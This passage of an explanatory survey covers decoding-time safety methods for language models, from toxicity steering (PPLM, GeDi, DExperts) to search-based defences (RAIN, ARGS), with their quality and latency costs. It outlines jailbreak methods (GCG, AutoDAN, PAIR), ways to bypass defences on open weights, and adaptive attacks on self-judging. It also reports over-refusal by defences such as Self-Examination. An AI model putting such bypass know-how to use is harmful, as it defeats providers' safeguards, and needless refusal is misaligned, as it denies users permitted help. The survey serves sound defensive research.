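# Decoding-time safety interventions and what they cost in quality, delay and user experience

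## How a model chooses each token, and how harm and quality are scored

Decoding-time safety interventions keep a language model from giving harmful answers by changing how software picks words as it generates the answer. Much of their appeal is that nobody has to retrain the model for each new rule. Researchers have worked on these methods since 2019, at first to keep insults and slurs out of generated text and later to stop people from persuading chatbots to help with bombs or fraud. The drawbacks are lower-quality answers, longer delays, and disruption to what users see on the screen when the software changes an answer partway through.

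### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. In a loop called decoding, software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches its length limit.

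The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. The first few tokens therefore strongly affect the rest of the answer. An answer that opens with "Sure" tends to continue quite differently from one that opens with "Sorry".

Suppose someone asks for something dangerous, and the model has only five tokens to choose from for the start of its reply. The logits below are invented, but their pattern is realistic. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) shows the chatbot Vicuna-7B under attack with "Sure" far ahead and "Sorry" and "As" (as in "As an AI") lower on the list of candidates.

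| First token | Logit | Softmax | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 4 | 63.6% | 86.5% | 73.1% | 66.5% |
| Here | 3 | 23.4% | 11.7% | 26.9% | 24.5% |
| Sorry | 2 | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0 | 9.0% |
| As | 1 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Purple | 0 | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0 | 0 |

Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax. With uᵢ as the logit of token i, the probability becomes

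pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the leading tokens, and one above 1 spreads it more evenly (at T = 2, "Sure" falls to 42.9% and "Purple" rises to 5.8%). Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it keeps "Sorry" as well as "Sure" and "Here", because the latter two total only 87.0% in the table.

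Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, where they had GPT-2 Large continue passages under different decoding rules. Searching for the most probable continuation produced repetitive text, with the name of one Mexican university appearing over and over. Sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish, which they attributed to the tail, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are chosen too often. In the toy example, even a 1.2% chance of "Purple" at each step means about a 90% chance of at least one such error over 200 tokens. A fixed k handles this badly because sometimes hundreds of next words would be reasonable and sometimes only one or two, whereas top-p lets the number of candidates vary.

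Truncation can remove a refusal entirely. With k = 2, "Sorry" is no longer a candidate in the toy example, so resampling cannot produce it. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used default settings of temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 and top-k 20 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the toy example, these settings leave only "Sure", with 80.7%, and "Here", with 19.3%. Adding 3 to the logit of "Sorry" before truncation, under the same settings, gives "Sorry" 80.7% and "Sure" 19.3%. Much of the work on decoding-time safety involves finding which logits to change and by how much. The multiplier that sets the size of the change is called the intervention strength.

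### Between training and filtering

Most of a chatbot's safety comes from training. After the model has learned to predict web text, developers train it further, usually by combining fine-tuning on instructions, reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of better and worse answers), according to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026). Most of the time, the resulting model follows ordinary instructions and refuses requests that break the developer's rules.

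A jailbreak is a prompt that gets such a model to produce what it would normally refuse. Xu and colleagues formally define the attacker's problem as finding the prompt that maximizes the probability of a continuation from some desired set, such as one beginning "Sure, here is how to make a bomb". Some people write jailbreaks by hand, using role play or a story within a story (DeepInception is a template for the latter). Others automate the search. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a suffix that looks like random characters, AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has a second language model revise the prompt until it works. Training against attacks has improved, but the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) put sophisticated attackers' success rate at around 50% when they had ten attempts.

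A provider can also filter the finished text by running a guard model, a classifier that judges whether a prompt or an answer is unsafe, and blocking whatever it flags. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter can block an answer but does not determine what should replace it. It also notes that fine-tuning is costly, can erode general abilities, and has to be repeated whenever the goal or the model changes.

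Decoding-time intervention acts after training but before there is a finished answer to block, and it can steer the model towards a better response than a blank one. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) criticises such methods for adding computation, making answers less useful and transferring poorly from one model to another. Developers increasingly combine safeguards at training, deployment and monitoring so that one failure does less damage, and decoding-time intervention can be one of these safeguards.

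These defences work only where the provider controls decoding. A company that serves a model from its own machines runs the decoding loop, and users cannot change it. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs their own loop and can leave the defence out. They may not need a clever prompt, since Xu and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which changing the sampling settings alone was enough to jailbreak many open models. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, also identifies open-weight models as those whose misuse is hardest to prevent and trace. This limit is serious because open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the November 2025 update.

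### Streaming and the stored state

Chat products usually stream their answers, sending each piece of text as the model generates it, so users can start reading before there is a finished answer to filter. OpenAI's *Streaming responses*, a guide for developers, warns that this makes moderation harder because partial answers are more difficult to evaluate. OpenAI's own moderation scores arrive only after the full output exists, by which time a user may have read all of it.

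A provider that wants to stream and still correct mistakes has to catch them early and back up. How much computation backing up takes depends on what the software stores. In a standard transformer, attention layers compute two vectors for each token, a key and a value, which let later tokens draw on it. As Hugging Face's *Caching* explains, these vectors never change once the model has processed the token, so software keeps them in a KV cache rather than recomputing them at every step. To delete the last 40 tokens, the software drops the last 40 entries from the cache. The earlier entries remain valid, so generation can resume from that point.

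A token's cache entry depends on all the tokens before it, as *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) notes, so new wording at the start of a conversation means the model must process everything after it again. Adding text at the point of the rewind avoids this reprocessing.

Rewinding takes almost no extra work in a pure attention model, but the provider of a hybrid model has to build that ability. Newer models such as Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash are hybrids, in which some layers use attention and others keep a single running summary of fixed size. According to *ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026), that summary can't be rolled back efficiently, because each new token blends into it and the update has no efficient inverse. The same problem arises in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts a few tokens and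 the large one accepts or rejects them. The popular serving software vLLM handles it by saving a full snapshot for every drafted token. *ReplaySSM* instead saves an occasional checkpoint and the raw inputs since then, up to 16 in its tests, so dropping rejected drafts only requires moving a pointer, as in a pure attention model. This works for a few drafted tokens, but a safety rewind of 40 would go back past the latest checkpoint, so the software would have to keep older ones.

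### Where an intervention can act

An intervention can change the token scores, as in the toy example, where a helper raises some logits and lowers others before the draw. The helper may be a classifier, or a second model whose scores are compared with those of the base model, whose answer the user receives. SafeDecoding, for instance, boosts tokens to which a safety-tuned copy of the base model gives a higher probability than the base model does.

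An intervention can also leave the probabilities unchanged and instead generate several candidate tokens or passages, score them and keep the best. If none is acceptable, it goes back to an earlier point in the text.

The remaining option is to change the context, the text on which the model conditions, for example with a new system prompt or a sentence inserted into the partly written answer. A method can combine these options. For example, rollback with introspection holds the newest tokens back from the user, deletes them if a guard flags them, and has the model criticise its draft before continuing.

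### Scoring harm

The harmful response rate is the share of answers that a classifier labels harmful. Hu and colleagues use an open guard model trained for the HarmBench safety benchmark. It takes the request and the answer and outputs yes or no, under instructions to ignore vague or very short instances. The rate depends heavily on the prompts, and a well-trained model given ordinary risky questions has a low rate even without a defence.

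Attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain the harmful answer, as judged by some rule or model. Undefended models can score 100%. The two rates have different denominators, so they can't be meaningfully compared.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on how success is judged. Xu and colleagues use a keyword test that counts an answer as a successful attack unless it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI", so even off-topic rambling can count. They also had GPT-4 rate harm from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme), and the two measures can disagree sharply. One defence they tested, Retokenization, breaks the prompt's words into smaller pieces. Against the DeepInception attack on the chatbot Llama2, it raised the attack success rate from 10% to 40%, while the harm rating fell from 1.18 to 1.16. The model produced almost nothing harmful in either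 case, but with the defence it used the expected refusal phrases less often. The keyword test can also miss successful attacks, because an answer that apologises and then complies passes as a refusal.

### Scoring quality

Early work on steering leaned on perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

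so a value of 10 means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. High values suggest broken text. Low ones are not automatically good, however. Holtzman and colleagues found the repetitive loops at the low end and argued that generated text should have about the same perplexity as human text.

Researchers mostly measure the quality of a chatbot's answers by having another model judge them. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10 across eight kinds of task, including writing, mathematics and coding. A judge win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge model prefers the tested answer to a reference answer to the same prompt. In Hu and colleagues' set-up, GPT-4o both writes the reference answers and judges the comparisons. If it favours text that resembles its own, the absolute win rates will be inaccurate, though differences between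 two defences on the same base model should be less affected.

Over-refusal means refusing, blocking or diluting the answer to a harmless request, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests treated this way. Einbinder and colleagues define a broader category, unnecessary intervention, as any change to an answer that would have been safe if left alone. The changed answer may still be helpful but have lost some of the original's style or detail, and a count of refusals doesn't measure that loss.

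The choice of prompts matters at least as much to a quality score as the choice of judge. Hu and colleagues measured quality on BeaverTails, a safety benchmark full of risky questions. A polite refusal can be a good answer there, so a high score is little evidence of how well the same system handles a tax question or a sorting algorithm. Self-Examination, another defence in Xu and colleagues' comparison, prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is harmful and substitutes a stock refusal if the reply is yes. On Llama2, it cut the success rate of the PAIR attack from 18% to zero, but the model's score on MT-Bench, which uses ordinary prompts, fell from 6.38 to 1.31. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the detector flagging harmless answers, which would make it a severe case of over-refusal. On Vicuna, the score fell only from 6.70 to 6.48, so a result for one model may not hold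 for another.

### Scoring delay

The token-time ratio is the average time per token with a defence divided by the average time without it. Self-Examination had a ratio of 1.45 on Llama2, meaning that each token took 45% longer on average. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps a defence from looking fast because its refusals are short, but it also spreads any pause over the whole answer, so a defence with a low ratio can still cause a pause that the user notices.

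Wait tokens reflect that experience more closely. They measure how long a user waits while the system buffers or rewrites text, expressed as the number of tokens the model could generate in that time. If the system withholds the latest b tokens and rewrites them r times, the wait is b × (1 + r). With b = 40 and one rewrite, the wait is 80 tokens, or 1.6 seconds for a model that produces 50 tokens a second. Hu and colleagues chose this unit so that results would not depend on the machine or implementation. The measure excludes the time the guard model takes to check the text, and a large guard that checks often can add a fair amount.

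## Steering away from toxic text, 2019 to 2022

The language models of 2019 and 2020, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, continued whatever text a user gave them. They had learned from huge collections of web pages and reproduced the insults, slurs and threats in those pages. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happened. They split 100,000 sentences from the web in half and had five models continue each first half 25 times. They scored the continuations, each up to 20 tokens long, with Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments. Its score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion.

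Later researchers adopted the two metrics from this work. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores 0.5 or more. Even after harmless prompts, toxicity probability ranged from 44% to 60% across the five models. GPT-2's was 48%, which implies that at least about 2.6% of its individual continuations were toxic.

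Gehman and colleagues reduced GPT-2's figure from 48% to 23% by training it further on about 150,000 non-toxic documents. But repeating such training became harder as models grew. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2, and Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) argued in *DEXPERTS* that fine-tuning at this scale was becoming infeasible for most researchers. A blocklist of swearwords took little computation but only reduced the figure from 48% to 43%. Much toxicity depends on context, as in Liu and colleagues' example of the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where the dangerous next word is "her".

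### PPLM: changing the stored state

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, left the model's weights alone and changed its stored keys and values instead. Their method, PPLM, adds a classifier with a single layer, which estimates from the model's internal activations whether the text is toxic. For each new token, the software does the following:

1. It runs the model forward and obtains the classifier's estimate.
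2. It runs a backward pass to compute the gradient, which shows how small changes to the stored keys and values would change that estimate.
3. It shifts the keys and values in the direction that lowers toxicity, and repeats the process 3 to 10 times.
4. It runs the model once more with the altered keys and values and samples the next token.

Without safeguards, the shifts produce unrealistic text that still gets a good score from the classifier. PPLM therefore penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far the altered next-token distribution has moved from the original. It also samples from a blend of the altered distribution p̃ and the original p, proportional to p̃^γ × p^(1−γ), with γ usually between 0.8 and 0.95.

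PPLM's safety results were uneven. It cut the share of toxic continuations from 63.6% to 4.6% after strings of text that other researchers had found to trigger racist output from GPT-2. With ordinary one-word prompts, the share fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". Gehman and colleagues found that PPLM lowered toxicity probability after harmless prompts from 48% to 17%, better than further training. Liu and colleagues, using a larger GPT-2 and a retrained classifier, found almost no change (52.0% to 51.8%). PPLM may need careful retuning for each model, which would make it harder to plug into a new one.

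PPLM was also very slow, because it ran the large model forward and backward up to ten times for each token, whereas ordinary decoding needs one forward pass. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) timed the largest GPT-2 at 0.060 seconds per token on its own and 3.116 seconds with PPLM. At that rate, a 200-token answer takes more than ten minutes instead of 12 seconds.

### FUDGE and GeDi: classifying the next token

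Two later methods avoided the backward passes by working only with the base model's output. They start from Bayes' rule:

p(next token | text so far, safe) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × p(safe | text so far + next token)

The base model already provides the first factor. The second is harder to compute because an ordinary classifier has to run once for every possible next token, and a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens.

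Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, reduced computation by using a small classifier and checking only the base model's 200 most probable tokens. They trained the classifier on unfinished texts labelled with the properties of the full text, so that it could predict those properties before the text was complete. In one test, the model had to complete a couplet with a ten-syllable line that rhymed with "fear". FUDGE chose "pretty" before "clear" so that the rhyme fell on the tenth syllable. Yang and Klein tested control of poetry, topic and formality, but not toxicity.

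GeDi computes the second factor for the whole vocabulary at once. Krause and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-2 with 345 million parameters to write text under one of two labels, "toxic" or "non-toxic". At each step, GeDi runs this small model under both labels and compares the probabilities of each possible next token. If the first token of a text has a probability of 4% under the toxic label and 1% under the non-toxic one, and the labels are equally likely beforehand, the token has an 80% chance of belonging to toxic text.

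GeDi then multiplies each token's base probability by its estimated chance of being non-toxic, raised to a power ω. At the recommended ω of 30, a token with a 90% chance of being non-toxic keeps about 4% of its weight before rescaling, and one with a 50% chance keeps about a billionth.

GeDi took 0.095 seconds to generate each token, more than 30 times faster than PPLM. In ratings of 100 samples per model, average toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3. Linguistic quality was slightly higher than GPT-2's, at 3.44 against 3.23 on a scale from 1 to 4. Other researchers who tested GeDi got less favourable results.

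### DExperts: adding a difference of logits

GeDi converts its two sets of probabilities into a classification before it changes the base model's output. Liu and colleagues skipped the classification. Their method, DExperts, uses a safer model fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and an unsafe model fine-tuned on toxic ones, which they call the expert and the anti-expert. All three models process the same text. If z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits from the base, safer and unsafe models, the new logits are

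z̃ = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

where α is the intervention strength. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each token's base probability by (p⁺/p⁻)^α and rescales the results to sum to one.

The table below applies the formula to the prompt about the rejected advance, with three possible next words, invented logits and α = 2.

| Next word | Base logit | Base probability | Safer model's logit | Unsafe model's logit | New logit | New probability |
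|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 3 | 66.5% | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10.7% |
| his | 2 | 24.5% | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 78.7% |
| the | 1 | 9.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10.7% |

If both auxiliary models give logits of 2, 2.5 and 1, every difference is zero. The logits then remain 3, 2 and 1, and the probabilities remain 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, however large α is. The probabilities also stay the same if the safer model's logits are all higher by 1. With α = 2, the new logits are 5, 4 and 3, but the softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, which haven't changed.

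Small models trained on narrow data can steer a large general one because the method subtracts one small model's predictions from the other's. Both were trained on online comments, so both assign higher probability to wording typical of comments, and the subtraction largely cancels this shared bias. When Liu and colleagues replaced the safer model with the base model, the unsafe model no longer had a counterpart from the same domain. Toxicity still fell substantially, but the text became less fluent and more repetitive.

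DExperts also truncates the base model's candidates before it adds the difference between the auxiliary models' scores. With p = 0.9, the auxiliary models can only reorder tokens in the base model's top-p set, so a high score from the safer model can't bring back an absurd token. Like any truncation, this also removes harmless words outside the set.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Large with α = 2, using 10,000 harmless prompts, but only 1,000 for PPLM because it is slow. They used a larger GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the generated text. They measured diversity as the number of different three-word sequences among a prompt's continuations, divided by the length of the text.

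| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.45 | 0.85 | 0.094 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.58 | 0.86 | 25.39 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 36.0% | 31.21 | 0.84 | 0.094 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.03 | 0.83 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, unsafe model only | 19.1% | 52.02 | 0.73 | 0.248 |
| DExperts, small auxiliary models | 11.8% | 38.20 | 0.83 | 0.186 |
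| DExperts, large auxiliary models | 12.8% | 32.41 | 0.84 | 0.334 |

DExperts cut toxicity probability by about three quarters. With large auxiliary models, its perplexity was close to what further training achieved, but generation took about three and a half times as long as with GPT-2 alone. With small auxiliary models, generation took twice as long and the text was somewhat less fluent. Increasing α, which sets the strength of the steering, gradually lowered toxicity further and raised perplexity.

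Human raters found a more modest benefit. They compared pairs of continuations for 120 prompts and judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 ten percentage points more often than the reverse, and they rated the two equally fluent. A small gap is expected because most single continuations of harmless prompts are harmless, whereas the automatic metric uses the most toxic of 25.

The method needs only the base model's output and a shared vocabulary. When Liu and colleagues applied it to a version of GPT-3, toxicity probability fell from 51.5% to 11.1%, even though OpenAI's interface gave them only the 100 most probable tokens at each step. They also found that fine-tuning on about 650 toxic comments for three minutes on one graphics processor was enough to match GeDi's reduction in average maximum toxicity. A developer could therefore build an unsafe model for a new kind of harmful text with fairly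 little data and computing time.

### Contrastive decoding and its plausibility mask

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, used subtraction to improve the quality of text, with no safety aim. They noticed that small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, and reasoned that a token much more probable under the large model than under the small one was likely to be a good choice. This required no training, since they could use existing models such as OPT-13B and OPT-125M, with 13 billion and 125 million parameters. Each token's score is

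score = log p_strong − log p_weak = log(p_strong / p_weak)

DExperts keeps the base model's preferences when its other two models agree. This score has no separate base term, so when its two models agree, every token scores zero and there is no basis for choosing among them. The ratio also ignores each token's absolute probability.

Li and colleagues give an example in which the right continuation is "1961", which has a probability of about 0.1 under the strong model. The nonsense token "NetMessage" is very improbable under both models, at 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the strong one and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the weak one. But it is about 37,500 times as probable under the strong model, so its score of about 10.5 is the highest of all. "1961" would match that score only if its probability under the weak model were below three in a million.

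The opposite error occurs when the next token is easy to predict. For example, the models split "unicorn" into two tokens, "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is only 0.0006, and many wrong tokens score higher.

To prevent both errors, Li and colleagues added a plausibility mask, which keeps a token only if

p_strong(token) ≥ 0.1 × the probability of the strong model's top token

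In the first example, the top token's probability is between 0.1 and 1, so the threshold is between 0.01 and 0.1. "1961" passes, and "NetMessage" fails by a factor of millions. After "unic", the threshold is about 0.099 and the other tokens have a combined probability of 1%, so only "orn" passes. The mask leaves fewer tokens for the subtraction to rerank when the strong model is confident.

Without the mask, the perplexity of the generated text rose from 17.77 to about 200,000. Researchers later adapted contrastive decoding to defend against jailbreaks, and a 2025 comparison again found that subtracting without a mask made quality collapse.

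With the mask, the method did well in its original task. Human raters preferred its text for coherence 2.6 times as often as they preferred text from top-p sampling, and for fluency 1.4 times as often. It also had the best scores on MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing.

A follow-up study, Su and Xu's *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022), cast doubt on that score. It compared contrastive decoding with contrastive search, which uses a single model and penalises tokens too similar to earlier ones. Contrastive decoding had the higher MAUVE score on all three kinds of text tested, for example 92 to 84 on news. Yet human raters preferred contrastive search in 65% to 68.5% of comparisons and contrastive decoding in 29.5% to 33%. Su had helped invent contrastive search, but the raters did not know which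 method produced which text.

### Side effects for minority groups

Toxicity scores had a similar problem, with more serious consequences. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied further training, PPLM, GeDi and an output filter to a medium-sized GPT-2. They then measured perplexity on three sets of non-toxic tweets: one in White-Aligned English, one of equivalent tweets in African-American English, and one of tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Perplexity here measures how well the steered model predicts text that people wrote, so a rise means the model has become worse at handling that language.

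PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned English tweets and by 4.3 on those that mentioned minority identities. With GeDi, the gap grew as steering got stronger. Perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English without steering, and almost 400 times as high under strong steering. At the recommended ω of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, so the main comparison used 0.3. Some of the general increase probably came from steering with data from online comments and testing on tweets, but this doesn't readily explain why the increase was so much larger for some groups.

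Crowdworkers saw the effect in generated text. They read the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect, and compared each steered continuation with one from plain GPT-2. More than 80% found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt, although GeDi had received good quality ratings in Krause and colleagues' own test. All the methods did worse on African-American English, where they tended to change the subject. After a prompt about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman, PPLM's continuation included "he was like, 'Oh you're from Michigan'".

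The researchers traced the problem to the labels in the training data. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mark it as toxic, and the names of minority groups appear frequently in toxic comments because much abuse is aimed at them. A classifier or auxiliary model learns these associations, and steering then pushes the base model away from using the dialect or mentioning the group. Xu, Pathak and colleagues warn that users may have to switch dialect to get good results. They also mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

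They did not test DExperts, but Liu and colleagues trained its auxiliary models on the same comments, so its formula could amplify the same associations. If the unsafe model makes "gay" four times as probable as the safer model does, then α = 2 divides the word's weight by 16, even in a friendly sentence. The toxicity scores in the DExperts table would not reveal this, because Perspective API tends to have the same bias and would rate text that avoids the word as less toxic.

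### Toxicity scores and human judgement

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested how reliable Perspective API's toxicity scores were after steering. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter model and three interventions, separately and together: removing toxic documents from the training data, PPLM, and an output filter. The filter generated up to four continuations and returned the first with a very low toxicity score, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualified. After harmless prompts, the filter alone reduced toxicity probability from 44% to 5%, PPLM alone reduced it to 25%, and all three together reduced it to 1%.

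A pool of 49 annotators then judged 300 continuations per setting, with at least three ratings for each. The researchers oversampled high-scoring texts, which had become rare, and corrected for this in the averages. The annotators agreed that the interventions reduced toxicity overall. But after strong intervention, they considered most of the texts that Perspective API scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Perspective API gave 0.90 to a description of a Belgian-style ale and 0.95 to an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons.

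As an intervention removes toxic text, mistakes make up a larger share of what the classifier still flags. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of flagged texts from the ordinary model and 30.2% of those from the model with the most strictly filtered training data. Lowering the toxicity score further may therefore remove harmless text about minorities without making the output less toxic to a human reader.

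The annotators found almost no loss of quality. Ratings for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt stayed within four percentage points of the ordinary model's. That is encouraging, but the researchers had discarded PPLM's most repetitive outputs before the annotators saw them, and such ratings can't be used to tell which subjects a model has stopped writing about.

Such a gap may also barely change perplexity. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can increase the average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) by at most −ln(ε)/n for a text of n tokens. Suppose a filter accepts only one in every 100 million texts that mention a female actor, and accepts all other texts. For a 200-token text, the limit is 18.4/200, or about 0.09, so perplexity would rise by less than 10% even though the system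 would almost never write about female actors.

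## Search and rewinding guided by a score, 2023 to 2024

The toxicity methods of 2019 to 2022 mostly changed the odds of the next token and never went back to an earlier one. A harmless-looking token can lead to a harmful sentence, and these methods couldn't revise that choice once the harm was visible. From 2023, researchers tried looking further ahead by generating possible continuations, scoring them and keeping the best. Some methods also delete text that scores badly. All of these methods depend on a good way to score text.

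### RAIN: the model judges its own drafts

Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, used the base model itself as the judge, so their method needs no training and no data about human preferences. It treats the possible continuations of a text as a tree. Each branch is a token set, a short run of tokens. For each token set, the software records its probability under the base model, how often the search has visited it, and its value, which is the average judgement of the texts that pass through it. The search runs as follows:

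1. Starting from the text settled so far, called the root, the software samples several token sets from the model.
2. It picks the token set with the highest sum of value and an exploration bonus, and does the same at each further level until it reaches the end of a branch.
3. It asks the model whether the resulting text is harmful (−1) or harmless (+1). It also asks with the labels of the two options swapped and averages the scores, in case the model favours whichever option comes as "A".
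4. It updates the value of every token set on the path, and makes a smaller update to alternatives with a similar meaning.
5. It samples new token sets to extend the branch, then rewinds to the root for another round.
6. Once the most visited token set at the root has a high enough value, or the rounds run out, it commits that token set to the answer and starts again from there.

The score in step 2 is

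v + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

where v is the token set's value, p its probability, n the number of visits to it, and N the number of visits to all the alternatives at that level together. Li, Wei and colleagues set c to 2. The bonus favours probable token sets that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose the model gives "Here's how" a probability of 60% and "I can't" 20%. The first round follows "Here's how", and the model judges the result harmful. The score for "Here's how" becomes −1 + 2 × 0.6 × 1/2 = −0.4. The score for "I can't" is 0 + 2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, so the second round tries the refusal. Leaving aside the updates for similar meaning, if the model keeps judging the refusal harmless, it gets 12 visits before "Here's how" gets a second one. The search therefore selects the refusal, although ordinary sampling would have chosen it only a third as often as "Here's how".

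Li, Wei and colleagues tested RAIN on sensitive questions from HH, a dataset that Anthropic built for training helpful and harmless assistants. They measured the harmlessness rate, which is the share of answers that GPT-4 classified as harmless, and compared RAIN with generating 500 complete answers and using the model to select the best one.

| Model | One answer | Best of 500, by its own judgement | RAIN | Accuracy of its judgement |
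|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4% | 64.4% | 69.3% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2% | 81.7% | 86.6% | 52% |
| LLaMA 30B | 82.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% | 81% |

The judge's accuracy, shown in the last column, explains much of the difference between models. Guessing would be right about half the time. If errors in both directions are equally common, a judge with 52% accuracy gives harmless text an average score of +0.04 and harmful text −0.04, a gap that is hard to detect when individual scores are +1 or −1. At 81%, the averages are +0.62 and −0.62, and a few rounds are usually enough to tell good branches from bad ones. Accuracy reached 98% for LLaMA-2 70B.

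Li, Wei and colleagues suggest that 500 samples helped so little because the space of possible texts is too large to search at random. That is hard to reconcile with the first column, where nearly two thirds of LLaMA 7B's single answers were harmless. For most questions, the 500 samples must have included plenty of harmless answers, and the model failed to pick them out. RAIN used the same weak judge and gained about five points, possibly because it averages many judgements of related texts, whereas picking one answer out of 500 relies on a single judgement that may be badly wrong.

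The larger models stayed as helpful under RAIN, while the smaller ones became slightly less helpful. Ten human evaluators compared answers from LLaMA-2 13B and confirmed the safety gain, with harmlessness rising from 89.5% to 96.6%. These models had no safety training, so a modern chatbot would start much closer to 100%.

RAIN took 3.8 to 4.4 times as long as ordinary decoding on the three large models that Li, Wei and colleagues timed. That is far less than 500 times, but a 4-second answer would still take 15 to 17 seconds.

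RAIN also gave some protection against jailbreaks. It cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds a suffix of random-looking characters, from 94% to 19% on Vicuna 33B, but only from 86% to 72% on Vicuna 7B. The attack optimised its suffixes against the models under ordinary decoding. In a footnote, Li, Wei and colleagues say they do not claim robustness to adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. An attacker who knew about RAIN could look for a suffix that also makes the model rate its own harmful answer as harmless.

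### ARGS: a reward for every candidate token

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback already have a judge, known as a reward model. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, by minimising

−log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer))

where r is the reward and the logistic function σ turns the difference into a probability. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, used such a model during decoding. At each step, their method takes the base model's k most probable tokens, adds each one to the text so far and computes

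score(token) = log p(token | text so far) + β × r(text so far + token)

It then picks the token with the highest score or samples according to the scores. The intervention strength β was 1.5 in the main tests, so a reward advantage of 1 multiplies a token's odds by e^1.5, or about 4.5.

With LLaMA-7B, ARGS raised the average reward on HH prompts by about 20% over greedy decoding. But the same reward model both steered the text and measured the improvement, and it matched human preferences on only 74.58% of pairs it had not seen in training. In a more independent check, GPT-4 rated ARGS's answer at least as good as the greedy one for 64% of prompts.

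Increasing β raised the reward up to a point, after which the reward fell and the answers drifted away from the prompt. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high β favours tokens that score well immediately but make the whole answer worse. One of their examples, produced at the ordinary setting, seems to show a mild form of this problem. Asked about winter gloves, ARGS recommended leather and then produced seven sentences in a row beginning "They are also". This was still more useful than the greedy answer, in which the model said it did not understand the question.

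ARGS is slow because the reward model must read every candidate. Each new token takes

T_base + k × T_reward

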